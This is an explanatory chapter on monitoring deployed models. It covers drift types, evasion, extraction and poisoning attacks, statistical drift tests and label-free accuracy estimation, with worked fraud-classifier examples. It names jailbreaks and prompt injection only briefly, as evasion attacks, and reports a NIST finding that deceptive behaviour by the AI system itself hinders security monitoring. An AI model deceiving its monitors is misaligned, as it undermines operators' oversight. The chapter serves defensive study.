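# Monitoring deployed models for drift and attack

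## What live queries can reveal about a deployed model

A machine learning model is a program that gets its rules from example data instead of from a programmer. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) divides machine learning into a training stage and a deployment stage. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. During deployment, the model works on new inputs for which nobody has supplied the answers. Each new input is a query, and inference is the computation that turns a query into an output.

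Developers usually test a model before they release it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests mostly run in controlled settings. Real use is far more varied, and the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. Both are reasons to monitor the model, which means measuring it while people are using it.

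Monitoring relies mainly on inference data, which includes the queries a deployed model receives, its outputs, and details such as account, time and rate. This section uses two invented services as examples. One is a payment-fraud classifier, which sorts card payments into honest and fraudulent and blocks the ones it scores as too risky. The other is a language model that a company sells through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send text prompts and get text back. An entry in each service's log might contain the following.

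| Field | Payment-fraud classifier | Language model behind an API |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Amount, merchant, country, device, time since the card's last payment | The prompt: a question, a contract, a block of code |
| Output | Approve or block | The text of the response |
| Confidence | Estimated probability of fraud, say 0.93 | A probability for each fragment of text, which the company may keep to itself |
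| Account | The card and the merchant | The customer's access key |
| Time | When the payment arrived | When the prompt arrived |
| Later outcome | A dispute from the cardholder, perhaps weeks later | A rating or a complaint, more often nothing |

The last row is difficult because it requires the correct answer for each input, called its label, and after deployment labels often arrive late or never. If the classifier blocks a payment, nobody may find out whether the cardholder would have disputed it. Many prompts have no single correct answer.

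### Drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. To detect it, an operator collects a sample of normal data, called the reference data, and compares it with a window, which is a batch of consecutive live queries tested as a whole. The operator can make this comparison with a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Payments already consist mostly of numbers and categories, but for prompts the operator first converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together.

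What such a comparison can show depends on what has changed. Write x for an input and y for its label. The probability of meeting a particular pair splits up in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(x) is the distribution of inputs, P(y) is the distribution of classes, P(y | x) is the probability of each label given an input, and P(x | y) is the distribution of inputs within each class.

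In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of correct answers for a given input, P(y | x), does not. Suppose the payment company signs up an airline, and large foreign payments grow from 2% of traffic to 15%. A €900 ticket bought from abroad is no more suspicious than it was last month, but such payments are now much more common. How much this hurts the classifier's performance depends on how well it learned to classify them from the few in its training data.

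Label shift is drift in which the shares of the classes change but each class looks the same as before, so that P(y) moves and P(x | y) stays put. Say thieves steal a retailer's card records, and fraud rises from 0.2% of payments to 1%, with fraudulent payments looking just as they always have. Suppose also that the classifier blocks 80% of fraudulent payments and 0.5% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 payments it used to block 160 fraudulent and 499 honest ones, so about one block in four was right. Now it blocks 800 and 495, and about three in five are right. The classifier is the same and so are both of its rates, yet a block means something different. (A borderline payment is also likelier to be fraud than before, so P(y | x) does move a little here. But the whole change comes from the class shares, and knowing the new shares is enough to correct for it.)

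Concept drift is the harder case because the correct answer for a given input changes, so P(y | x) itself changes. For example, a shop runs a promotion on €50 gift cards, and thousands of honest customers buy them from newly registered phones. In the week the promotion ends, a fraud ring starts buying the same cards in the same way. The number of these payments hardly changes, and neither do the other features available to the classifier, but most of the payments are now fraudulent. Comparing inputs with reference data would not reveal the change. The language model has the same problem when an election changes the correct answer to a question about who governs a country.

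Real changes tend to mix these types. Official usage is also looser than the definitions above. NSA (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, defines "data drift" as a change in the statistical properties of the inputs, but then lists a change in how inputs and outputs relate as one of its causes. The other causes it lists are a new kind of data, such as an unfamiliar type of malware, and a bookkeeping error, such as a field that switches from miles to kilometres. The agencies treat drift as natural and expected, and warn that it usually starts with small performance losses that are easy to dismiss.

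### Attack

NIST uses the term "query access" for the ability to send queries to a model and read its answers. Some attacks need little more than this, and NIST considers them the most practical because the attacker needs no inside knowledge and uses the same interface as ordinary customers.

In an evasion attack, the attacker searches for an input that makes a model give a wrong or forbidden output. Against the fraud classifier, the attacker wants a fraudulent payment that the model approves. Against a language model, the attack is usually a jailbreak, which gets the model to answer a request it is meant to refuse. *Machine learning principles*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), classes both adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause a mistake) and prompt injection (text crafted to override a language model's instructions) as evasion attacks.

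In an extraction attack, someone queries a model in order to build a copy of it or of one of its abilities. The attacker collects enough pairs of queries and outputs, then trains a second model on them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it is legitimate when authorised. A company may distil its own large model into a cheaper one, for example, so distillation does not by itself prove bad intent. An attacker who copies the fraud classifier can also look for weaknesses in the copy, out of the operator's sight, and then try them on the original.

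In a poisoning attack, by contrast, the attacker places data where a model will train on it, in order to change the model. If the operator never trains on live data, a user's queries cannot poison the model. But many operators retrain on their logs, partly to keep up with drift, and then every customer contributes a little to the next version. The fraud ring could try to poison that version by getting its payments logged with the label "honest".

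Retraining can also go wrong without an attacker. Once the classifier blocks some type of payment, fewer outcomes for that type are recorded, so the next version's training data contains less evidence that the blocking was a mistake. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs shape the data later used to train or judge it.

### Why each can pass for the other

The signals of attack are queries that come unusually fast, repeat with small variations, or look unlike anything the service normally receives. Each query in a repeated series may look ordinary by itself, so stateful detection judges a query by comparing it with earlier ones. The signal of drift is a change in the mix of queries. Operators can find both signals in the same log. Under the baseline security standard for AI from the European standards body ETSI (2025), operators should analyse their logs to check that outputs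 remain as desired and to detect anomalies, security breaches and unexpected behaviour. The standard lists data drift and data poisoning as example causes.

An attack also changes the mix of queries. If criminals run thousands of small payments to find out which stolen cards still work, the share of small payments jumps, and a drift test will flag the change. Conversely, a retailer that joins the language model's API and asks for 50,000 product descriptions in one night sends fast, near-identical prompts from a new account, which is roughly what an extraction attack might look like. NCSC notes that a spike in a model's error rate may follow an attack, data drift, or inputs unlike the training sample, and that operators cannot rely on the model itself to detect the spike.

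As a rule of thumb, NSA and its partners suggest that gradual change in a model more likely means drift, while abrupt and dramatic change more likely means that someone is trying to compromise it. They give no measurements to support this, and their own list of causes of drift contains counterexamples. A switch from miles to kilometres happens overnight. The effects of a merger might also be sudden. In the agencies' example, staff begin to access data in new patterns, which an AI system could misread as security threats. An attacker who knows of the detector could also change tactics to defeat the rule. It seems safer to treat speed as one clue among several. This is closer to the ETSI standard, under which operators and developers watch for "sudden or gradual changes" that could affect security.

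A detector's true positive rate is the share of real attacks or failures it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Together, these rates describe how well the detector separates real problems from harmless cases. Even a very low false positive rate can matter a great deal. At a million harmless queries a day, a rate of 0.1% produces a thousand false alarms, and someone has to decide what to do about each.

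### The British advice on logging

The 2022 edition of NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* recommends collecting and monitoring both the content of queries and their metadata, such as the frequency and patterns of querying. The current edition drops that sentence but keeps most of the reasoning. Many attacks involve querying a model repeatedly, "often at a much faster rate than a typical user". These include attempts to recover the training data, overwhelm the service or find evasive inputs.

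In the current edition, NCSC asks operators to know what expected inputs look like and to set criteria for anomalous ones. Operators should also be able to audit inputs and outputs, and to investigate a compromise that nobody noticed at the time. A log that the operator deletes after a week is no help with an intrusion discovered after a month. The centre suggests automated monitoring and regular review of what it flags, and mentions query rate limits as a common response. It sets no thresholds. What counts as suspicious differs from system to system, and the operator has to work it out from the system's intended use, starting early in development.

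Expected input is fairly easy to picture for the fraud classifier, because amounts, countries and devices have known ranges. It is much vaguer for a general-purpose language model, which accepts almost any text. The language model's log is also more sensitive, since prompts may contain medical histories or company secrets. Leaving out names does not fully solve this. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and activity details could help an outsider identify users even when an identifier reveals nothing about them.

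The NCSC also gives advice on continual learning, which it defines broadly as any case in which data from operation affects the model's behaviour. It says that a model that keeps learning can follow drift and is harder to attack because it keeps changing. But retraining on user input and feedback also "opens a new attack vector", because people who may be untrusted can then alter how the model behaves. The 2022 edition gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with users and was corrupted by malicious input. The NCSC therefore advises operators to treat a retrained model as a new one and test it accordingly.

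All of this is advice about what to build. The NCSC says its principles are neither a checklist nor a full assurance framework, and it acknowledged in the 2022 edition that many defences from academic research may be imperfect or untested outside academia.

### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026), published by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives the broadest recent picture of the field. CAISI staff began with 23 papers and drafted a set of monitoring categories, partly with suggestions from three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside experts, and one with 157 attendees. These figures add up to 216, although the same appendix also gives a total of more than 250 participants, and the acknowledgements give about 200 outside experts. Two reviewers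 sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the literature review grew to 87 papers, with a cutoff of June 2025.

Rao and colleagues arrive at six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality
- security: whether it is safe against attacks and misuse
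- compliance: whether it follows the relevant laws and directives
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

Drift belongs mainly to the first category, while evasion, extraction and poisoning belong mainly to security. The categories overlap. For example, an unexplained change in the query log could belong to either.

Overall, they find that people across the field agree on the need for monitoring, but that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology are still "nascent". Workshop attendees complained that they lacked standards to monitor against and didn't know what to measure. One asked whether anybody had assessed the commercial tools, and another said it was unclear what the plan is once an anomaly turns up. The barriers listed for functionality include detecting drift and the shortage of reliable correct answers. The only barrier listed specifically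 for security is deceptive behaviour by the AI system itself. Problems with reporting incidents and flaws are listed among the challenges common to all six categories.

This evidence is testimony, and CAISI tested no detectors. The quotations come from notes because nobody recorded the sessions, and the counts measure what people chose to discuss. For instance, the reviewed papers dealt with security more often than workshop attendees did, while attendees talked more about human factors. Still, the testimony is hard to dismiss as evidence of what practitioners feel they lack, and some of the gaps are very basic. Attendees asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted "deviation thresholds" for how far a system may move from its baseline before someone has to act.

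## Testing whether the inputs have changed

A drift test on inputs needs no labels, so an operator can run it on the day the queries arrive. To set one up, the operator chooses the reference data, the window of queries to compare with it, a way to represent each input as numbers, a measure of the distance between the two samples, and a threshold for the alarm.

### From a query log to an alarm

The reference data should show the model working normally. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) recommends a small dataset that represents the data on which the developers validated the model. For the fraud classifier, this might be 50,000 payments from the month in which the company last checked its accuracy. The training data is a poor choice if the test uses the model's outputs, since models tend to be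 more confident on examples they were trained on.

A window can cover a fixed time, such as a day, or a fixed number of queries. Shorter windows allow earlier detection but give noisier results. Longer ones can reveal smaller changes but dilute brief ones, since an hour of strange traffic makes up only about a twenty-fourth of a day's window.

Next, the operator decides which numbers to compare. For payments, the simplest approach is to test each feature separately. Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* that this misses correlations between features. For example, if gift cards and night-time payments each keep the same share of all payments, but people start buying most of the gift cards at night, no test of a single feature would detect the change. For prompts, operators usually compare embeddings. For any classifier,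 they can also run the test on the probabilities the model produces.

The last step is to decide how large a distance is too large. Many tests express this as a p-value, the probability of a distance at least this large if nothing had changed. In a permutation test, the operator estimates it by pooling the two samples, shuffling and splitting them again, and recomputing the distance, and repeats this a few hundred times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the original, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026), which uses a drift test to look for extraction, instead compares many pairs of normal batches and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of their distances. If the batches come from different days, this threshold also allows for ordinary day-to-day variation,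 which shuffling does not.

### Four ways to measure the difference

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares a single number, such as the payment amount, across the two samples. Let F_ref(z) be the share of reference payments of at most z euros, and F_live(z) the same share in the window. The statistic is the widest gap between the two curves:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_live(z)|

If 60% of reference payments but only 45% of live payments are €40 or less, and the gap is no wider at any other amount, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is 0.15. With 500 payments in each sample, the threshold at the 5% level is about 0.086, so this counts as a change. With a million in each, the threshold falls to about 0.002, and the test will flag differences too small to matter.

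The population stability index (PSI), common in credit scoring, sorts values into bins and compares the shares. Write r_i for the share of reference data in bin i and l_i for the share of live data:

PSI = Σ (l_i − r_i) · ln(l_i / r_i)

Suppose the shares of small, medium and large payments have changed from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The small payments contribute (−0.1) · ln(0.8) ≈ 0.022, the medium ones contribute nothing, and the large ones contribute 0.1 · ln(1.5) ≈ 0.041. The total is about 0.063. A common industry threshold is 0.2, so this change would not trigger an alarm, even though the share of large payments has risen by half. Unlike a p-value, that threshold does not depend on the number of payments in the window, which matters a great deal when the window is small.

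Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole lists of numbers, so it suits embeddings. It uses a kernel, a function k(a, b) that is near 1 when two inputs lie close together and near 0 when they lie far apart. A common kernel is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ), with σ set to the median distance between points. For reference inputs x_1 to x_m and live inputs y_1 to y_n, the usual estimate is:

MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j) − [2/(mn)] Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, y_j)

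MMD² is the average similarity among reference inputs, plus the average similarity among live inputs, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages should be about equal and MMD² should be close to zero. If the averages are 0.50, 0.56 and 0.48, MMD² is 0.10. The number of similarities to compute grows with the square of the sample size, from about two million for two samples of 1,000 inputs to about 200 million for two samples of 10,000.

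The classifier two-sample test checks whether a classifier can tell reference inputs from live ones. The operator labels the reference inputs "old" and the live inputs "new", trains a classifier on half of each, and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, its accuracy should be about 50%. With 1,000 held-out inputs split evenly between old and new, accuracy above roughly 53% would be hard to explain by chance. The operator can also see what has changed by examining the inputs the classifier most confidently labels new. One drawback is that the operator must train a new classifier for every window, which Roschewitz and colleagues give as their reason for leaving the test out of their comparison.

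### "Failing Loudly" and what came after

For years, the standard comparison of these methods was *Failing Loudly* by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2019. It used two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), and altered the test images in ten ways, including adding random noise, rotating and zooming, removing examples of one class, and making adversarial changes. The alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. Each detector received between 10 and 10,000 altered images and tested for a change at the 5% significance level. The paper repeated every experiment over five random splits of the data.

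They mainly varied the representation, running tests on raw pixels, several kinds of compressed image, and the outputs of a classifier trained for the original task. Lipton and two other colleagues had proposed using such outputs to detect label shift. The researchers ran a KS test on each of the classifier's ten outputs, which are probabilities for the ten classes, and raised an alarm if any p-value fell below 0.05 divided by ten. This simple method did best overall, detecting 47% of the shifts from 100 images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. To their surprise, separate KS tests did about as well as MMD on the whole list of numbers. Operators could therefore use a deployed classifier's own outputs to detect drift.

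Detection rates varied widely around the averages. The output test caught more than half of strong alterations from just 20 images, but it caught light noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images. It detected the removal of one class only 40% of the time from 1,000 images.

Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022) repeated the benchmark in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*. They used a classifier-style test in which software takes up to five minutes to pick and tune the model that separates old inputs from new ones. The test uses the model's graded score because a yes-or-no answer would discard information. The table shows the share of shifts each test detected.

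| Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier test of Rabanser and colleagues | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Automated test of Kübler and colleagues, raw pixels | 46% | 67% | 87% |

So the advantage of the output test disappears once there is plenty of data. Kübler and colleagues also found that it can miss light noise. With 10,000 images, their test detected 80% of these shifts from raw pixels but only 3% from the classifier's outputs, because light noise barely changes a good classifier's outputs.

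The same split is clearer in medical images. Roschewitz and colleagues varied the share of sick patients, the share of women, or the scanner in sets of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. Output tests were best at detecting label shift, here a change in the share of sick patients. But they detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of women on chest X-rays, and 25% of scanner changes on mammograms from 250 exams. MMD on image embeddings detected at least 80% of those scanner changes with every trained encoder (the network that produces the embeddings), but on average it missed more than half of the changes in the share of sick patients. Encoders trained without labels worked best, including one trained only on everyday photographs.

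With 1,000 images, running both tests together detected nearly every kind of shift over 80% of the time. The combination also helps to identify the type of shift. Roschewitz and colleagues estimate the new class shares from the model's outputs, resample the reference data to match them, and test again. If the difference disappears, they attribute it to label shift. With 1,000 images, this method identified label shift correctly 95% of the time on average.

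These results all come from images, from changes the researchers made themselves, and from single tests at a known moment, whereas an operator has to run the test every day.

### What repeated testing does to false alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. If the payment company tests 200 features every day, it should expect ten false alarms a day. If the features are independent, the chance of a day with none is about 1 in 28,000.

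The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 features, a feature then raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05/200 = 0.00025, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%. This limit holds even when the features are correlated, but the stricter threshold may miss a modest change in one feature. The limit also applies to each day separately, so a year of daily checks could include about 18 days with false alarms. An operator can correct for the whole year of tests in advance, but this makes each test even less likely to detect a real change.

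Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured false alarms over a simulated month. Singh drew 30 daily batches at random from a census table with 14 features, so the data did not drift. With ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when each batch held 50 people, 29 days with 100 people, about 12 days with 150, 1.6 days with 200, and practically none with 300 or more.

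Much of this is expected. When nothing has changed and the reference sample is large, PSI with B bins averages about (B − 1)/n for a window of n inputs. With ten bins and 50 inputs, chance alone therefore gives an average PSI of 0.18, just below the threshold, so some of the 14 features will exceed it nearly every day. With 150 inputs the average is only 0.06, so 12 days of alarms is more than the formula predicts. Features with rare values may explain the excess.

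Other parts of the study are less convincing. Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms, but the detailed tables list the same counts with and without it. The study also gives the corrected level as about 0.007, but 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036. Its results are still a useful warning that a detector with few false alarms can also miss drift. MMD with default settings almost never gave a false alarm, but detected almost none of the drift that Singh added to the age feature.

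### Methods built for continuous watching

Some methods carry evidence over from one moment to the next instead of starting afresh with each window. The oldest in common use is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954. In a simple version, the operator tracks a number x_t whose normal average is μ, subtracts a small allowance k, and adds up what remains:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)

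The monitor raises an alarm when S_t reaches a chosen level. Suppose foreign payments are normally 2% of the total, the allowance is half a percentage point and the alarm level is three points. If the share rises to 3%, the sum grows by half a point a day and the alarm comes on the sixth day, even though no single day looked unusual. This version catches only increases, so operators run a second sum for decreases. The settings are hard to choose because operators seldom know what the change will look like. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) argues that standard CUSUM makes very strong assumptions about the data both before and after the change.

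*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, a method that does not require guessing how fast the data will change. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and checks the possible ways to split it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance is likely to explain, ADWIN signals a change and drops the older part. The window grows while the data are stable, which helps with gradual drift, and shrinks after a change. Bifet and Gavaldà proved bounds on ADWIN's rates of false positives and false negatives. Because ADWIN tracks an average, it can miss a change that leaves the average the same.

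Researchers often apply detectors like this to a model's error rate, which requires labels, and two benchmark papers from 2026 do so. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* tuned each detector on all datasets but one and tested it on the one left out. SEED, STEPD and ABCD consistently beat the other detectors across types of drift. Five months later, *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* still called the evaluation of drift detectors "poorly standardized and conceptually fragile", so that ranking probably isn't settled yet.

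#### Betting against "nothing has changed"

A conformal martingale is a running test whose error guarantee holds at every moment, however long the operator watches. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use one to decide when a model needs retraining. It works as follows:

1. Give each new query a score for how strange it is, for instance its distance from the nearest training example.
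2. Rank that score among all the scores so far. The share that are higher, with ties broken at random, is the p-value. If nothing has changed, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Bet on the p-value before seeing it. The bettor starts with a capital of 1, which each bet multiplies by 1 + ε(p − 0.5). Here ε is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones, and 0 for no bet.
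4. Raise an alarm if the capital reaches a level c.

While nothing changes, every bet has an average return of exactly 1, so the bettor's capital is not expected to grow. Ville's inequality limits the probability that the capital ever reaches c to at most 1/c. If the operator raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, even if the operator checks after every query for ten years. The capital can grow quickly when strange queries arrive. For example, a bet on small p-values multiplies it by 1.45 each time p is 0.05, so 13 such queries in a row take it past 100.

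Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched the data to red wines. The median alarm came at the 29th red wine with the distance score, which ignores labels, and at the 70th with a score based on the prediction errors of a random forest (an average over many decision trees). This change was drastic, and subtler drift would take longer to detect.

The bettor slowly loses money while the inputs stay the same. The longer this lasts, the more the capital has to recover after a change before it can reach c. Vovk and colleagues therefore also compare the current capital with its lowest past value, as CUSUM does. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least c queries before a false alarm. For a service with a million queries a day, c = 10,000 could mean about a hundred false alarms daily.

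Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) show in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that if the data changes after T observations, the standard method can need a further number of observations proportional to T to detect it. A detector that has run for a year might therefore take many more months to detect a change. Their version starts a new bet at every moment and combines the results, with weights that keep the original guarantee. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of T, divided by a measure of how different the new data is. They prove that, for late changes, no method with the same guarantee can do substantially better. In one simulation, their method was up to about 350 times faster.

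All these guarantees assume that the order of the queries carries no information before the change. Real traffic rarely meets this assumption, because people shop differently at weekends, and office workers send different prompts from students at midnight. A sensitive martingale will eventually detect these patterns and raise an alarm about a real change in the data that the operator already knew about. Rabanser and colleagues listed the correlation between neighbouring moments as an open problem for drift detection.

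#### Adapting to mild changes

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han et al., 2025) aims to make the alarm more selective by running two martingales. One monitors only the inputs. When it detects a change, the system begins to estimate how much more or less common each kind of input has become, and reweights the older scores accordingly. The main martingale then tests whether the model's errors still look normal after this adjustment. The system diagnoses a covariate shift too extreme to adjust for if both martingales have reacted, and concept drift if only the main one has.

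In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of patients after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction ranges still contained the right answer at least 90% of the time, as intended. An ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. When they introduced concept drift instead, WATCH took 116 cases on average to detect it, compared with 537 for an earlier method that tracks the error rate directly and has a comparable guarantee. An ordinary martingale was just as quick (115), so the advantage of WATCH is that it avoids needless alarms. The researchers later corrected their main theorem, which had omitted a condition, and report that the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

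The main martingale needs the correct answer for every case, so for the fraud classifier only the input martingale could run live.

### Fixed or rolling reference data

The test can compare each window of inputs with fixed reference data or with data that rolls forward, such as the previous month's. This choice determines which changes the test can detect.

If foreign payments grow by one percentage point a month, from 2% of the total to 14% after a year, PSI with two bins (foreign and domestic) never exceeds about 0.004 between consecutive months. PSI against the original month passes 0.2 in the eleventh month and ends near 0.25. A rolling reference would miss the whole change because every step is small. For the same reason, it gives little protection against someone who slowly corrupts the reference data.

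A fixed reference has the opposite problem. Once the payment company has signed up its airline, every later window differs from the old data, and the alarm keeps sounding until somebody approves a new reference. Seasonal differences, such as those between June and December, also set off the alarm. A rolling reference absorbs a lasting change within a month or so, but it can also do so too soon. In some of the wine experiments of Vovk and colleagues, where each new wine joined the data used for ranking the next, the evidence of a change stopped growing after a while because red wine had become a normal part of that data.

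A rolling window doesn't automatically solve the problem of daily or weekly cycles. *FLAME* (2024) describes KSWIN, a detector that runs a KS test between two parts of a sliding window, and warns that KSWIN returns many false positives when the data is strongly periodic and the window is large. Comparing a Monday with earlier Mondays would avoid some of these false positives.

Roschewitz and colleagues favour comparing a rolling window of live data with a fixed reference sample. This seems the better default, because the fixed sample reflects the conditions in which somebody last confirmed that the model worked. A second test against recent data can catch sudden breaks, such as the switch from miles to kilometres, even while the first is still flagging an old change. However, running both tests produces more false alarms.

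### A real change may do no harm

A correct alarm from a well-calibrated test shows that the inputs differ from the reference data, but not whether the model gives worse answers. Rabanser and colleagues found two differences that did not matter to the classifier. In one experiment, they used photographs of objects from many angles, with one half of the rotation as reference data and the other half as live data. Their tests correctly detected the difference, but the classifier remained just as accurate. They also found a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers generally treat as samples from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and a KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion, but this made no practical difference to the classifier.

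A tiny p-value is therefore strong evidence of a change, but the change may be small or irrelevant. In a service that handles a million payments a day, almost any difference is statistically significant. The size of the distance is a slightly better guide, but it only measures how far the inputs have moved, and a large movement in one feature may affect the model's predictions less than a small movement in another. Monitoring the model's outputs instead helps only partly, because label shift, for example, changes them even when the model recognises each class as well as before.

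Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling only a few of the most informative inputs. The operator selects the inputs that the old-or-new classifier labels as new with the highest confidence, has people label them, and checks the model's answers. In their experiments, this gave a good estimate of the loss in accuracy with a hundred to a thousand times fewer labels than the full sample would need. Other tests are designed to respond only to harmful changes, such as the one in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022). An ordinary input test does not show how a change affects accuracy, and Klaise and colleagues named this as one of the main open research problems in monitoring.

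## Estimating accuracy when correct answers are late or missing

An operator with labels for the new queries could measure how much harm a change does by counting the model's wrong answers. Until those labels arrive, the operator has only the model, some older labeled data, and the new queries. The operator cannot determine the model's accuracy on the new queries from these without an assumption about what has changed.

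### Why the inputs are not enough

In the gift card example, suppose that purchases of €50 cards from newly registered phones make up 8% of payments, that the classifier approves all of them, and that it is right about 98% of everything else. If the buyers are honest customers, the classifier's accuracy is about 98%. If they are a fraud ring making exactly the same purchases, its accuracy is about 90%. The queries and outputs are identical in both cases, so any method that uses no labels must give the same estimate for both. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error, 94%, is still off by about four points in both cases. More traffic does not help, because it only gives more precise information about the inputs.

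*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on estimating accuracy without new labels. Even an operator who perfectly knows the old distribution of inputs and labels, and the new distribution of inputs, can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if this knowledge, together with assumptions about the drift, leaves just one possibility for P(y | x), the probability of each label given an input. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new data.

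An operator can estimate accuracy without new correct answers by assuming either covariate shift or label shift. Under covariate shift, the operator can reweight the old labelled examples to match the new mix of inputs, provided the old data covers every kind of input that now arrives. Under label shift, the operator reweights the classes instead. The two assumptions can give different accuracy estimates from the same data.

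For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 labelled payments are fraudulent (far more than in reality, to keep the numbers simple). Of the payments from new phones, 160 are fraudulent and 160 are honest. The classifier blocks these 320 and allows the rest, so it is right 80% of the time. Then the share of payments from new phones rises from 32% to 50%.

- Under covariate shift, half of the payments from new phones are still fraudulent. There are now more of these hard cases, and accuracy falls to 72%.
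- Under label shift, fraud has risen from 20% to 50% of payments, and four-fifths of it still comes from new phones. Accuracy stays at 80%.

Garg and colleagues prove the same point for two classes with bell-shaped distributions. No method is right under both assumptions, and the unlabelled data are not enough to determine which one holds.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced in the same paper, relies on the model's confidence in its answers. It works as follows:

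1. Run the model on labelled reference data that played no part in its training, and record its confidence in each answer.
2. Find a threshold such that the share of answers below it equals the share of answers that are wrong.
3. Estimate the live error rate as the share of live answers below the same threshold.

Suppose the classifier answers ten reference payments with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.58, and gets two of them wrong. The threshold should have two reference confidences below it, to match the number of errors, so 0.70 works regardless of which two answers were wrong. Now suppose ten live payments have confidences of 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.78, 0.72, 0.69, 0.64, 0.61 and 0.55. Four are below 0.70, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. Averaging the live confidences would give 77%.

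The table shows some of the results, measured as the average difference between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points. The two-model method trains the same model twice and counts how often the copies disagree.

| Live data | Average confidence | Two-model disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, new collections and artistic versions | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 images with artificial damage | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
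| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds within the same classes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new kinds within the same classes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was consistently the best of these methods, but an estimate that is typically 11 or 18 points off is of little use for detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 88%. And new kinds of input within a familiar class, such as a new type of fraud, are common in deployment.

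A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. ATC can still work if the model is somewhat miscalibrated. If the model is equally overconfident on old and new data, the threshold is just higher. The method fails when drift changes the relation between confidence and correctness. If fraudsters learn to imitate regular customers, the classifier may approve their payments with 97% confidence, and the estimated accuracy can rise while the true accuracy falls. Garg and colleagues describe an artificial case in which ATC is exactly right, and show that narrowing the range of one input feature makes ATC overestimate accuracy.

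Recalibrating the model on the old labelled data usually improved the estimates, but it cannot guarantee that the model will be calibrated on new data. Recalibration reduced ATC's error from 2.1 points to 0.8 on the first set of ImageNet images in the table, but increased it from 2.6 to 4.9 on artificially damaged ImageNet images.

### Testing for harm through disagreement

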